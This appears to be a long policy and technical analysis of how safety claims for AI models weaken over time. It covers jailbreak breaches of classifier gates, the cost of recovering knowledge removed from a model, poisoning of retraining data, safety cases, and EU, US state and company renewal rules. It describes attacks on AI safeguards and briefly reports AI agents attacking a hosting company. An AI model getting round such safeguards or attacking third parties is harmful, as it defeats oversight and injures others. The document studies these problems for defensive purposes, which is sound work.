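Even good monitoring covers only the conversations a provider is allowed to read. Anthropic notes that retention limits and privacy constraints restrict its own monitoring. If a provider has agreed to delete a customer's conversations, it can't search them when it learns about a new jailbreak. The gate may have worked equally well for that customer, but there is much less evidence that it did. A safety argument should therefore include the share of traffic that is monitored and an assessment of whether an attacker could easily move to the rest.

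A similar problem arises when a company offers its model through other companies' platforms. Anthropic reports that the gate is the same on all of them, but that monitoring and repairs work somewhat differently from one to another. A repair is complete only when it has reached every platform, because an attacker can choose which one to use.

The cycle also covers only the subjects the provider has specified. The gate on Claude Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons, though Anthropic was considering others. When a provider adds a subject, it has to write new rules about what to block, create new training examples and run new red-team tests. It starts with no evidence for that subject, even if the gate is old and well tested.

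Retraining also gives attackers a way to tamper with the classifier. In tests on an openly available classifier, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026, *Rapid Poison*) found that attackers could corrupt the examples used for retraining, making the classifier block harmless requests or miss attacks. A provider that retrains automatically therefore has to protect the training data as well as the classifier.

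### Harm before the repair

A repair can't take back answers that an attacker already has, and how much this matters depends on the kind of harm. The attacker from the first section needs 200 answers and can get 20 a day once he is past the safeguards, so he finishes in ten days. If the provider notices the breach after four days and repairs the gate a week later, he has everything he needs. If it notices on the first day and finishes the repair on the third, he has about 60 answers and has to find another way in.

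The relevant period therefore runs from the first successful use to the repair. A target of "days to weeks" covers only the part after discovery. If breaches usually go unnoticed for a month, reducing the repair time from a week to a day makes little difference, and the provider would do better to spend the money on monitoring.

Peng and colleagues conclude that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm and an attacker needs many successful requests over a long period. It may be inadequate where a single answer could cause serious damage. Anthropic argues that biological weapons mostly fit the first case. The experts it consulted thought that AI models would help mainly with long, skilled processes that often fail, so an attacker would need to ask for help many times. The company therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks and accepts that its gate may let through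 single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

This argument is reasonable, but it will weaken if models get better. A stronger model may give an attacker in one long answer what used to take twenty, or do part of the work itself. The attacker would then need fewer answers, which would leave less time for a repair. The company acknowledges that it may have to revise its assumptions about how long an attacker needs access.

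The argument is already weaker for cyberattacks. Under Anthropic's draft scale, a single answer can be serious enough to require a response by itself, such as one revealing a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. An attacker who gets such an answer once may never need the jailbreak again. A gate against this kind of misuse therefore has to depend more on blocking the first attempt, because a fast repair mainly protects against the next attacker.

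### What happens when people use the models

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments on attacks. Another kind of test gives people ordinary access to several models and checks whether the safeguards stop them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some tasks could be used for harm as well as for legitimate research, and the longest took up to 13 hours. Participants did all the tasks on a computer, with no laboratory work.

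Zhang and colleagues report that access to language models raised participants' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and that 89.6% of those with access gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards do little to reduce dangerous use in realistic situations.

The 89.6% is less direct than it sounds, because the researchers asked participants for general notes after each task and had a language model look through them for complaints about safety filters. The suggested questions covered unhelpful or frustrating answers but didn't mention safeguards, so someone who met a refusal and tried another model might not have written about it. The coding also seems unreliable on a related point. It recorded language model refusals for 24.7% of the participants who had access to the models, but also for 22.1% of the control group, who had to work without them.

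The models used in the study also matter. Participants had access to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several others, all from 2025 or earlier. A third of all messages went to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhang and colleagues don't describe the gates around these models. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under its lower safety standard and introduced the gate against biological weapons with Claude Opus 4. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which became available halfway through the study.

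Some safeguards were clearly active. When the researchers gave the most sensitive set of tasks directly to four leading models, two refused most or all of the requests. But the participants could switch models, so a refusal by one hardly hindered them if another would answer. In that situation, a strong gate on one model mostly leads attackers to switch to a competitor's model, and the protection is only as good as that of the least protected model that can do the task.

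Also, not all of the tasks were ones that a gate should block. Many were questions that a biology student or laboratory technician might ask, which the gates described in the previous section deliberately allow. The study is therefore good evidence that the safeguards of mid-2025 seldom kept novices from getting useful help with sensitive biology. It provides much weaker evidence about whether novices could have got answers that a gate was designed to stop, and no evidence about the gates of late 2026.

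### Gates that changed after release

Public accounts of gates that providers changed after release are less detailed than the experiments. For GPT-5.5, they report that AISI broke the safeguards and OpenAI then updated them, but they include no results from attacks on the updated safeguards.

In a second case, from 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 and made it available worldwide. The company's account is more useful for understanding how the gate now works than for judging whether it had failed. The redeployment doesn't by itself show a failure, since a company can withdraw a model for other reasons.

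The gate against cyberattacks sorts requests into four groups. It is meant to block requests with little legitimate use, such as help with ransomware, and "high-risk dual use" requests, such as help breaking into a system to test its security. Security professionals do this second kind of work every day, but the company intends to keep blocking it until it has better ways to give access to people it can trust. The other two groups are lower-risk security work, such as searching for flaws that existing tools can already find, and ordinary defence, such as installing updates.

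The gate also blocks a large share of the lower-risk group and some harmless requests as a "safety margin", so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, though it is unclear whether the change came at the first launch or when the model returned.

Widening the margin is quicker than retraining because the provider only has to move the boundary. It can also help against new attacks, if the classifier scores them as even slightly suspicious. However, it also causes the model to refuse more legitimate requests. A programmer trying to secure a website may be refused help, and if that happens often, he may switch to a model with a weaker gate. A wide margin therefore makes most sense as a temporary measure while the provider collects evidence and improves the classifier.

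The company says the gate may change again as it learns from real use, and it has opened a programme for security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. A reviewer who looks at the gate six months later will need to know which margin was in force during each test.

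## How should a reviewer weigh claims that weaken at different rates?

A reviewer examining a model a year after release may find a pre-release test of knowledge removal and a week-old red-team report on the classifier gate. The newer report isn't necessarily the stronger evidence. To compare them, the reviewer needs an argument that connects each test to a level of risk and a date. Engineers call this a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a stated setting.

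According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers maintain them from the start of a system's development until it is decommissioned. An open-weight model is never decommissioned, because people can keep using copies of it for as long as they want.

### A gate case with a one-month clock

Clymer and colleagues' example safety case covers a hosted assistant that, without safeguards, could give real help to someone planning large-scale harm. Its main claim is that the assistant with safeguards doesn't raise expected harm above a threshold, *T*. The hypothetical developer first uses experts' judgement of capability tests to argue that only one route to harm matters, in which a novice uses the assistant to carry out a particular kind of attack. The rest of the case is about that route.

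Each member of the red team produces a curve showing how many harmful requests they got answered after each number of hours. The developer tests account bans separately. During the main test, it doesn't ban red team members, but tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time that a second team needed to get a new account. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to cover longer attacks.

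An "uplift model" turns this effort into risk. Let *a* be the expected number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) the chance of success after *t* days of work, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to work. The expected harm is then

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Safeguards change only *p*(*t*), by making an attacker need more days to reach the same chance of success. The uplift is *R* with the guarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant.

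Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 attackers a year start a project, and each has a 1% chance of success if he finishes it. Without safeguards, the project takes 20 days, and half of them would persist that long. With safeguards, it takes 200 days, and only one in twenty would. Expected successes fall from 0.1 to 0.01 a year. Clymer and colleagues call their model of this kind a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Experts have to estimate most of the inputs, including how long attackers will persist, and their estimates can change the result a great deal.

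The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below *T*. After release, the red team keeps searching for weaknesses, using whatever methods real attackers could find or buy. If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed *T*, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

To rely on that month, the developer has to support two claims: that it can correct the deployment within a month of seeing the danger, and that risk would stay below *T* for the next month even if every safeguard failed today. If both are true, the correction will arrive in time. But the risk forecast covers only one month, so the developer has to keep renewing it.

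In the simulation described earlier, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared. Clymer and colleagues assumed that the jailbreak would not lead more people to attempt an attack. A widely publicised jailbreak might well do so, which would leave the developer less than three months.

The case also requires the developer to keep the safeguards in place for as long as it offers the assistant. The only support for this is the developer's own commitments and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be able and willing to remove the safeguards. A reviewer should look for stronger evidence, such as a budget and named staff.

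### Inability cases have no such clock

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes an inability argument, which is that a system can't do something harmful even without safeguards. A removal claim is an inability argument combined with a claim about how much effort it would take to recover the removed knowledge.

In one example about cyberattacks, the developer identifies the easiest ways the model could enable serious harm, such as helping someone without technical skills attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a junior security specialist. The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for the real attack and sets a score the model must not reach. Evaluators also have to show that they tried hard enough to elicit the capability, using tools and fine-tuning if necessary.

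In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the developer monitors for new threats, has a procedure for revising the case, and can take the model offline in an emergency. But these measures support only the claim about novel kinds of cyberattack. The claim about known kinds depends on the test scores, and the template sets no deadline for repeating the tests. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark cautiously, so that somewhat better elicitation wouldn't make the model dangerous. This gives the developer a margin, but a reviewer can't tell how long it will last.

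They also acknowledge that an open model can't effectively be taken offline, and that its safety case therefore needs more foresight.

A later review found a similar gap in Google DeepMind's published case that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that outside reviewers ask how long such a case is valid and why, and that the developer state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The reviewers were concerned that the case relies on the model lacking some abilities that developers actively work to improve.

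Removal claims have a milder form of this problem. Developers try to build better coding agents and search tools, which can make removed hazardous knowledge easier to restore or replace, even though that isn't their aim.

### Cases that change with the system

Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases in 2024, in which the developer keeps updating the argument after release. Lee, Zhu and colleagues build on this idea in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). For a system that keeps changing, the main claim in their safety case is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The developer supports this claim by comparing the new version with the old one, dating all the evidence and setting alert thresholds for live measurements.

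Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* automates more of the work. Each test result becomes a machine-readable record tied to the exact file it describes, and software blocks a release if the records don't meet a set policy.

These methods work best for changes that the developer makes. They are much less useful for a removal claim about released weights, because the file never changes. The original test record would still match the file even if attacks became much easier.

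*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) instead updates confidence with evidence from operation. Its example is a simulated driving system that has to detect traffic cones. After *r* successes and *s* failures, belief in the claim is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), and the remainder is uncertainty. In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. During operation, confidence rises gradually while the detector meets its target and falls at once when it doesn't.

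This method would suit a gate, since one universal jailbreak should reduce confidence more than a week with no detected jailbreaks increases it. But attackers, unlike traffic cones, try to avoid detection, so such a week should count only to the extent that the provider's monitors are known to work. The method helps little with an open-weight model, because its developer doesn't see how people use it.

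*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes an evidence register that is closer to what a reviewer needs for a mixture of claims. For each piece of evidence, the developer records an owner, the exact system tested, a review date and, where necessary, an expiry date. Evidence for high-consequence claims must also list the events that would invalidate it. When the evidence expires, the claim becomes "Unresolved", which is useful because stale evidence doesn't make a claim false. Permission to deploy can't outlast the evidence it depends on.

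The register also limits how much the developer has to retest after a change. If evidence depends critically on a component, a minor change to that component requires a new test and a major change invalidates the evidence. If it depends on the component only peripherally, even a major change requires at most a review.

A provider that retrains a gate's classifier every day makes hundreds of small changes a year, which together could produce a very different classifier. Srivastava's rules don't model this accumulation, and organisations are left to set their own limit on it. The framework is also untested, and its worked example uses made-up data.

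### How fast the two claims weaken

The following example is invented, including all its numbers. A developer claims that a filtered model will withstand an attacker with a budget *B* of $1,000. On release day, restoring the capability costs $8,000, and that cost halves every eight months. After *t* months it is

*c*(*t*) = $8,000 × 2^(−*t*/8).

The claim lapses when the cost *c*(*t*) falls to *B*. If the cost starts at *c*₀ and halves every *h* months, this takes *h* × log₂(*c*₀/*B*) months. With *h* = 8 and *c*₀/*B* = 8, the claim lapses after 8 × log₂ 8 = 24 months.

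| Months after release | Recovery cost | Cost divided by budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8,000 | 8 |
| 8 | $4,000 | 4 |
| 16 | $2,000 | 2 |
| 24 | $1,000 | 1 |

A new method that cuts the cost of recovery tenfold would make the claim false even on release day, because recovery would then cost only $800. By month 16, a method that halves the cost would be enough.

Under these assumptions, the claim can therefore last at most 24 months. Suppose tenfold improvements appear randomly and independently, on average once every three years. The chance that none appears in 24 months is e^(−24/36), or about 51%, and the claim lasts about 17 or 18 months on average. This calculation assumes that the eight-month halving time covers only gradual changes such as cheaper computing. If it also covered new methods, the calculation would count them twice.

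A real developer may have much less margin. The computing costs that researchers have measured for restoring filtered models are all below $1,000, and nobody has reliably established how long those costs take to halve.

For the gate, suppose a new breach appears every two months on average and each stays open for 14 days, from the first time it works until the repair. If breaches appear independently at a constant rate *λ* and stay open for an average time *d*, the chance that at least one is open on a given day is

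1 − e^(−*λd*).

With *λd* = 14/60, this is about 21%. If patching stops when no breach is open, the chance that at least one is open after *t* months is 1 − e^(−*t*/2), which is 39% after one month, 78% after three and 95% after six. A provider that stops maintaining a gate can therefore lose most of the gate's protection within a few months.

The formulas also assume that repair time doesn't depend on how many other breaches are open, and that each repair closes one breach without opening another. But breaches may come in clusters, because one new technique can lead to several jailbreaks. If they arrived in pairs every four months, at least one would be open about 11% of the time. If the same engineers had to repair each pair one after the other, the figure would return to about 21%.

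A few unnoticed breaches can have a large effect because the result depends on the average time a breach stays open. If one in four breaches goes unnoticed for 180 days and the others still last 14 days, the average is 55.5 days and at least one is open about 60% of the time. A provider that calculated *d* only from the breaches it had found quickly would still report 21%.

The 21% is also not the probability of harm, because an attacker has to find the breach and use it for long enough. Cutting the average time a breach stays open from 14 days to five would reduce the share of time with an open breach to about 8%, and would stop most attackers who need ten days of answers from finishing their project.

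The gate in this example fails often but recovers, whereas the removal claim may hold for two years and then fail permanently. A reviewer who compared them only on release day would probably prefer removal, but one who looked three years ahead would prefer the gate, provided the developer could show that it would still be paying people to maintain the gate then.

### When age makes evidence stronger

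*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) warns that the age of evidence doesn't by itself determine how much to discount it. An old result is still evidence about the tested system. If the weights are frozen, that system still exists, so each new failed attack adds to the existing evidence about it.

Suppose each attack of a certain kind independently has the same chance *p* of success. The chance that *n* attacks all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is below 5% if *p* is larger than 3/*n*. So if *n* attacks all fail, a reviewer can be about 95% confident that *p* is no higher than 3/*n*. After 300 attacks without a success, that limit is 1%.

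Srivastava uses a stricter interval, which gives an upper limit of 6.0% after 60 failed attacks, while the simpler rule gives 5%. In Srivastava's hypothetical example, a safeguard first withstands all 25 attacks. The upper limit is then 13.7%, above the 10% the developer agreed to accept before the test, so the claim remains unresolved.

A low success rate per attempt may still be too high if attackers can try many times. At 1%, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

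The bound also covers only attacks like those in the test. If the red team made 300 attempts with three methods, it has strong evidence about those methods and hardly any about a fourth. Treating each method as one trial gives *n* = 3, and the upper limit on the chance that another method works is 63%. Even that limit is too low unless the three are a random sample of the methods attackers might use, and red teams mostly try the ones they know.

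Falling costs also weaken the evidence from past failed attacks. In the invented example, an attack that cost $1,000 on release day costs $500 eight months later, so $1,000 then buys an attack that would have cost $2,000 on release day. A developer who tests only up to the claimed budget therefore has little evidence for any date after release day. To support the claim for *m* months, even if falling costs are the only change, the developer has to test well beyond that budget, up to *B* × 2^(*m*/*h*), which is $8,000 for 24 months.

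Years without a published break are also weaker evidence than they appear, because people seldom publish failed attacks and there may have been few attempts. A reviewer should ask how many serious attempts there were, who made them, and what methods they used. Ten documented failed attacks by independent groups are much stronger evidence than three years in which perhaps nobody tried.

A long testing record is weaker evidence for a classifier gate than for knowledge removal, because each retraining changes the classifier. Failed attacks on last year's version count only as far as this year's version resembles it. Evidence about the organisation, however, can improve over time. If a provider has repaired thirty breaches over two years and can document how long each repair took, a reviewer has good reason to trust its estimate for the next one.

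### What to ask of each claim

The calculations depend on a few facts that a developer should be able to supply. The answers in the table continue the invented example.

| Question | Removal claim | Gate claim |
|---|---|---|
| What budget does the claim cover? | $1,000 in total; tests went up to $8,000 | A novice with $1,000 and up to 200 days |
| When was the last test? | Release day, with the best public attacks of that month | Last week, on a named classifier version and threshold |
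| What would trigger a re-review? | Month 16, or a method that halves the cost on a similar model | Any breach open for over 14 days, or a new main model |
| Who is watching? | A named outside group that repeats the attack every six months | The provider's monitoring team, with outside checks |
| What can be done if the claim fails? | On a hosted model, restrict access; for released weights, warn defenders and hold back the next release | Repair the gate, tighten the threshold or restrict access |

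A re-review trigger is an event or date, set in advance, after which a claim no longer counts as supported until someone tests it again. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) recommends deciding beforehand which changes or warning signs are enough to invalidate a claim, and how much must then be retested. Otherwise, a claim made at release can become outdated even if the system never fails a release test.

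The developer should set the date for a removal claim well before the claim is expected to lapse. A date of month 16 leaves eight months before the lapse to arrange a new test and respond to the result, and the margin at that point is still a factor of two. For an open-weight model, those eight months are useful mainly for warning others and improving defences elsewhere.

Breach counts can trigger a review of the gate. If breaches average one every two months, a provider should expect 1.5 a quarter, and five or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. A quarter with five breaches should therefore lead to a full review, even if the provider repaired each one on time. Six months without a breach should also prompt a check, because the probability of that is only about 5% at the same rate, which suggests that either the gate has become stronger or the monitors are missing breaches.

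Some researchers would repeat an audit only in response to events. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated a fairness audit of commercial language models over 13 months. The models had to decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of the four models first audited, two had been retired and one was no longer available through the same channel. The fourth had the same name but favoured graduates of elite universities only about four fifths as strongly as before. Facchini concludes that audits should be repeated when models change, rather than at fixed intervals.

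This is convincing for changes to a model, and it applies to any company that builds a product on another company's gated model. The notice periods that Facchini found ranged from nothing to six months, so such a company can't assume it will hear about a change in time. But misuse safeguards also weaken when attackers improve, and nobody is obliged to announce those improvements. A reviewer therefore needs a review date as well as a list of events. Under Srivastava's rules, the developer reviews the evidence when the date arrives or when a listed component changes, whichever comes first.

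A team that would lose its product if a claim lapsed shouldn't be the only one deciding whether a trigger has been reached. Goemans and colleagues note that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model.

Outside reviewers can't follow every change, though. The external review of Google DeepMind's case took six people about one day a week for three months, and a gate retrained daily would have changed about ninety times in that period. For a gate, reviewers can do more by checking how the provider renews its evidence. They might examine a sample of breaches and repair times, and plant some test attacks to see whether the monitors detect them. For removal, they can repeat the attack on the same weights and measure for themselves the resources it takes.

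### A filtered model behind a gate

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents inability arguments and misuse safeguards as different ways to show that a deployment is safe. A developer can use both by filtering the training data and then putting a gate around the model.

Suppose the developer in the invented example hosts the filtered model and lets customers fine-tune it, while the gate still checks every exchange. An attacker then has to both restore the missing knowledge and get the answers past the gate. If the weights leak, the attacker only has to restore the knowledge. The table assumes that no tenfold improvement appears, that the developer maintains the gate until month 24 and then stops, and that no breach is open when it stops.

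| Month | Recovery cost | Protection on the hosted service | Protection if the weights leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8,000 | Removal and gate; removal alone about 21% of the time | Removal, with a wide margin |
| 12 | About $2,800 | Removal and gate; removal alone about 21% of the time | Removal, with a smaller margin |
| 24 | $1,000 | Gate alone | None |
| 30 | About $600 | None, with a probability of about 95% | None |

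During the first two years, an unrepaired breach of the gate is less serious because the removal claim still holds. From month 24, the gate is the only safeguard, and the same 14-day repair time may no longer be acceptable. When one claim lapses, the reviewer should therefore reassess the other. The provider might respond by widening the gate's margin or ending customer fine-tuning. Without such a change, the model would be unprotected on about one day in five, even if the provider kept maintaining the gate.

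Multiplying the probabilities of failure can make the combination look much safer than it is. In the version of the example with random tenfold improvements, the removal claim has a 28% chance of having failed by month 12, and the gate has a 21% chance of an open breach on any day. The probability that both safeguards are down is about 6% if the failures are independent, but it could be as high as 21% if they tend to happen together.

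There are good reasons to expect some connection. A better coding agent could help the same attacker with both the fine-tuning and the search for a jailbreak. In a related case, O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking and found that a two-stage attack defeated both. Srivastava treats paired safeguards as possibly correlated unless a test with both weakened shows otherwise. A reviewer should do the same, and use 21% until the developer has run such a test.

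Protection can last longer when an attacker has to pay both to get past the gate and to recover the removed knowledge. If getting past the gate costs him $400, he has only $600 left for recovery, and the combined protection lasts until about month 30 instead of month 24. The extra protection lasts only while each attacker has to find his own jailbreak. Once somebody publishes one, getting past the gate costs almost nothing until the provider repairs it.

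Filtering can also make a gate look stronger in tests. Red teams usually count an attack as successful if it produces a detailed hazardous answer. A filtered model may be unable to write one even when the gate lets the request and answer through, so the test would credit the gate with stopping an attack it had missed. When the removal claim lapses, the developer would have no separate measurement of the gate. The developer should therefore test the gate around an unfiltered version of the model, and test removal with the gate switched off.

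Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants have long combined safeguards in this way. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that when engineers can give only weak assurance for one component, the design should include another that compensates, such as a guard that checks the system while it runs. However, they assume the guard itself has strong assurance. A classifier gate is also a learned model and breaks fairly often, so it can only partly compensate for a weak removal claim.

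### Can developers keep moving the standard?

A developer that can revise its safety case at any time may be able to change the standard whenever a safeguard is about to fall short of it. If its removal claim is close to lapsing, it could decide that an attacker with a $500 budget is more realistic than one with $1,000. In the invented example, this would extend the claim from 24 months to 32 without making the model any safer.

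Reviewers should separate the standard from the evidence. The risk threshold, the attacker's budget, the score at which a capability counts as restored and the events that trigger a new review should stay fixed between formal reviews. The developer can update test results, repair times and the safeguards themselves as often as necessary. If it wants to change the standard, it should publish the reason and report the result under both the old and new versions, so that readers can see whether the model would still have passed.

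This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a developer can keep the standard and change an estimate instead. Suppose that in month 23 it revises the halving time from eight months to twelve. The claim would then last until month 36. The revision may be correct, but the developer clearly benefits from it. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues also contains several estimates that are even harder to check, such as how long attackers will persist.

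A reasonable rule is to shorten a claim's life as soon as new information warrants it, but to extend it only after someone, preferably outside the company, has measured the recovery cost again. In month 23, that would mean running the attack at current prices. If recovery still costs well over $1,000, an extension is justified.

A developer sometimes needs to revise its standard, for example when it learns that attackers have more money than it assumed, or that one answer can now do as much damage as twenty did before. If it had to keep the original standard, its assurance case would address an outdated threat. Keeping the standard fixed also doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient, since the developer can choose an easy standard at the start, before anyone outside has seen the tests.

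## How often do rules and company policies require the evidence to be renewed?

Developers can postpone review dates they set themselves, so dates imposed by others matter. By October 2026, a European code and three American state laws had imposed some, and the largest developers had made promises of their own. The European code requires companies to update their safety reports on the most capable models every six months, with exceptions. The state laws mostly set yearly intervals. None of the four sets an interval for retesting a classifier gate, or for repeating attacks on a model after its developer has removed hazardous knowledge.

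### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models. The report explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions are re-review triggers, because the company must update the report if one of them occurs.

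An update is also needed if the model has become more capable through further training, new tools or more computing at run time. The same applies after a serious incident or near miss, even with a similar model from another company, or when researchers have materially improved evaluation methods. Better elicitation should count as such an improvement, since signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation and at least match what the relevant attackers could do. If a new method restored a removed capability for a tenth of the earlier cost, a signatory would have to reconsider its removal claim even though the model hadn't changed.

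A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. After any other event, it only has to finish within "a reasonable amount of time".

A signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (roughly, what its set-up allows it to do) haven't changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model is about as safe as one already assessed.

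The exemption for unchanged models is a serious gap for removal claims. A company can skip every six-monthly update for a filtered model if its weights and tools stay the same, even as attacks on it get easier. The code lists vulnerability to the removal of guardrails under "model affordances and other systemic risk sources", so the AI Office could argue that an easier attack is a change in affordances. But a company could answer that the vulnerability is one of the "other systemic risk sources", and the wording doesn't settle which reading is right.

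The code lists filtering training data and filtering inputs and outputs side by side as examples of safety mitigations. In practice, to test a removal claim, evaluators have to elicit what the filtered model can do and, if the company relies on the filter to call the risk acceptable, test the filter under attacks such as fine-tuning. For any mitigation, they must consider how likely it is to become more or less effective. These requirements are sensible for both removal and gates, but the review dates are the same for both.

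Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This gives outsiders some power to force a review, since a company would find it hard to ignore a published attack that works. But the evaluators have no right to see the company's monitoring records, which the AI Office learns about mainly through the company's own analysis in an updated report. After serious harm, the company must file an incident report within two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm.

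According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could start enforcing the underlying duties on 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. So there has been little time to see how strictly the Commission will interpret terms such as "materially" and "reasonable".

### Three American state laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is very similar because lawmakers replaced much of the original with California's wording (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's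 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of their duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified one.

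The yearly review covers the framework, which describes the company's procedures. A developer could review it every year, find it sound, and never repeat a removal test from three years earlier. The model report is closer to what a reviewer needs, but a frozen model never requires a second one. For a gate, whether a new report is required depends largely on whether a new classifier around the same model counts as a substantial modification, and the developer describes in its own framework how it will decide that.

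The laws also set a three-month deadline for summaries of the risk from a company's internal use of its own models, though companies can arrange a different schedule. Because the summaries are about internal use, they don't cover customers who try to get past a gate. The disclosure statements that New York requires every two years and Illinois requires every year are mainly about ownership and contact details.

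A universal jailbreak doesn't by itself count as a critical safety incident. The definitions require actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control. If a developer closes a serious breach before anyone is hurt, it has nothing to report. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

Many filtered models are also too small to be covered by these laws. Each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10²² calculations to train, by the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token. That is less than 1/4,000 of the threshold. The protein models described earlier are even smaller, though a much larger filtered model could qualify.

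Illinois requires an annual independent audit, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, get access to all materials reasonably needed, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days.

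The auditor's job is to check whether the developer complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. If the framework promises monthly red teaming, the auditor can check that it took place each month. If it promises only "regular" testing, the auditor has much less to check and still has no duty to attack the model.

California and New York also require large developers to follow the frameworks they write for themselves. In New York, a developer that doesn't comply can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A retesting date that a company sets for itself can therefore become legally binding, which gives companies a reason to set very few.

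### What the companies have promised

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy around regular Risk Reports, in which it assesses its models' capabilities and safeguards together. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, the announcement quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, promised a report every three to six months and gave outside reviewers access to a text with few or no redactions. That schedule is at least as frequent as the European code's, and the quoted passage has no exemption for unchanged models.

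Anthropic's change log shows that in April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's public mission, gained the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps separate sections on the timing of Risk Reports and on external review. An outside reviewer of a Risk Report can question the company's reasoning, but would need the underlying monitoring data to find a breach the company had missed.

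The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates the two kinds of claim more clearly. One report covers what a model can do and another covers whether the safeguards are sufficient, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both. A significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model, such as publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it, can require new reports. OpenAI decides whether to have outsiders test the safeguards. These rules may soon change, since Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite them after its agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

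Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in 2025, sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability. The margin is meant to be wide enough that a model won't reach the dangerous level before the next evaluation, and the company can test more often if progress speeds up. The testing interval is therefore tied to a safety margin, as recommended in the previous section for removal claims, but the company chooses both.

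Older versions of two of these policies tied retesting to progress in fine-tuning, which suits claims that knowledge has been removed from a model well. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning progress, and Anthropic planned a full assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation had accumulated. Both also tested after large increases in training computation.

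| Rule or policy | Regular renewal | Are inability and safeguard claims treated differently? | Does better elicitation lead to a retest? | Do monitoring results reach an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Model Report every six months, with exemptions | In how they are tested, but not in how often | Yes, if it materially undermines the old assessment | The AI Office gets the company's analysis and reports of serious incidents |
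| California SB 53 | Framework review every year | Separate topics in the framework, same schedule | Only if the developer's framework provides for it | After a critical incident, within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework review every year | As in California | As in California | After a critical incident, within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework review every year; audit every year from 2028 | As in California | As in California | As in New York; the auditor can see what is needed to check compliance |
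| Anthropic | Risk Report every three to six months | Assessed together in one report | It should at least be reflected in the next report | Outside reviewers see the report when a review takes place |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | New reports with a major release or change in deployment | Yes, in separate reports | The main triggers are changes to the model or its deployment | At the company's discretion |
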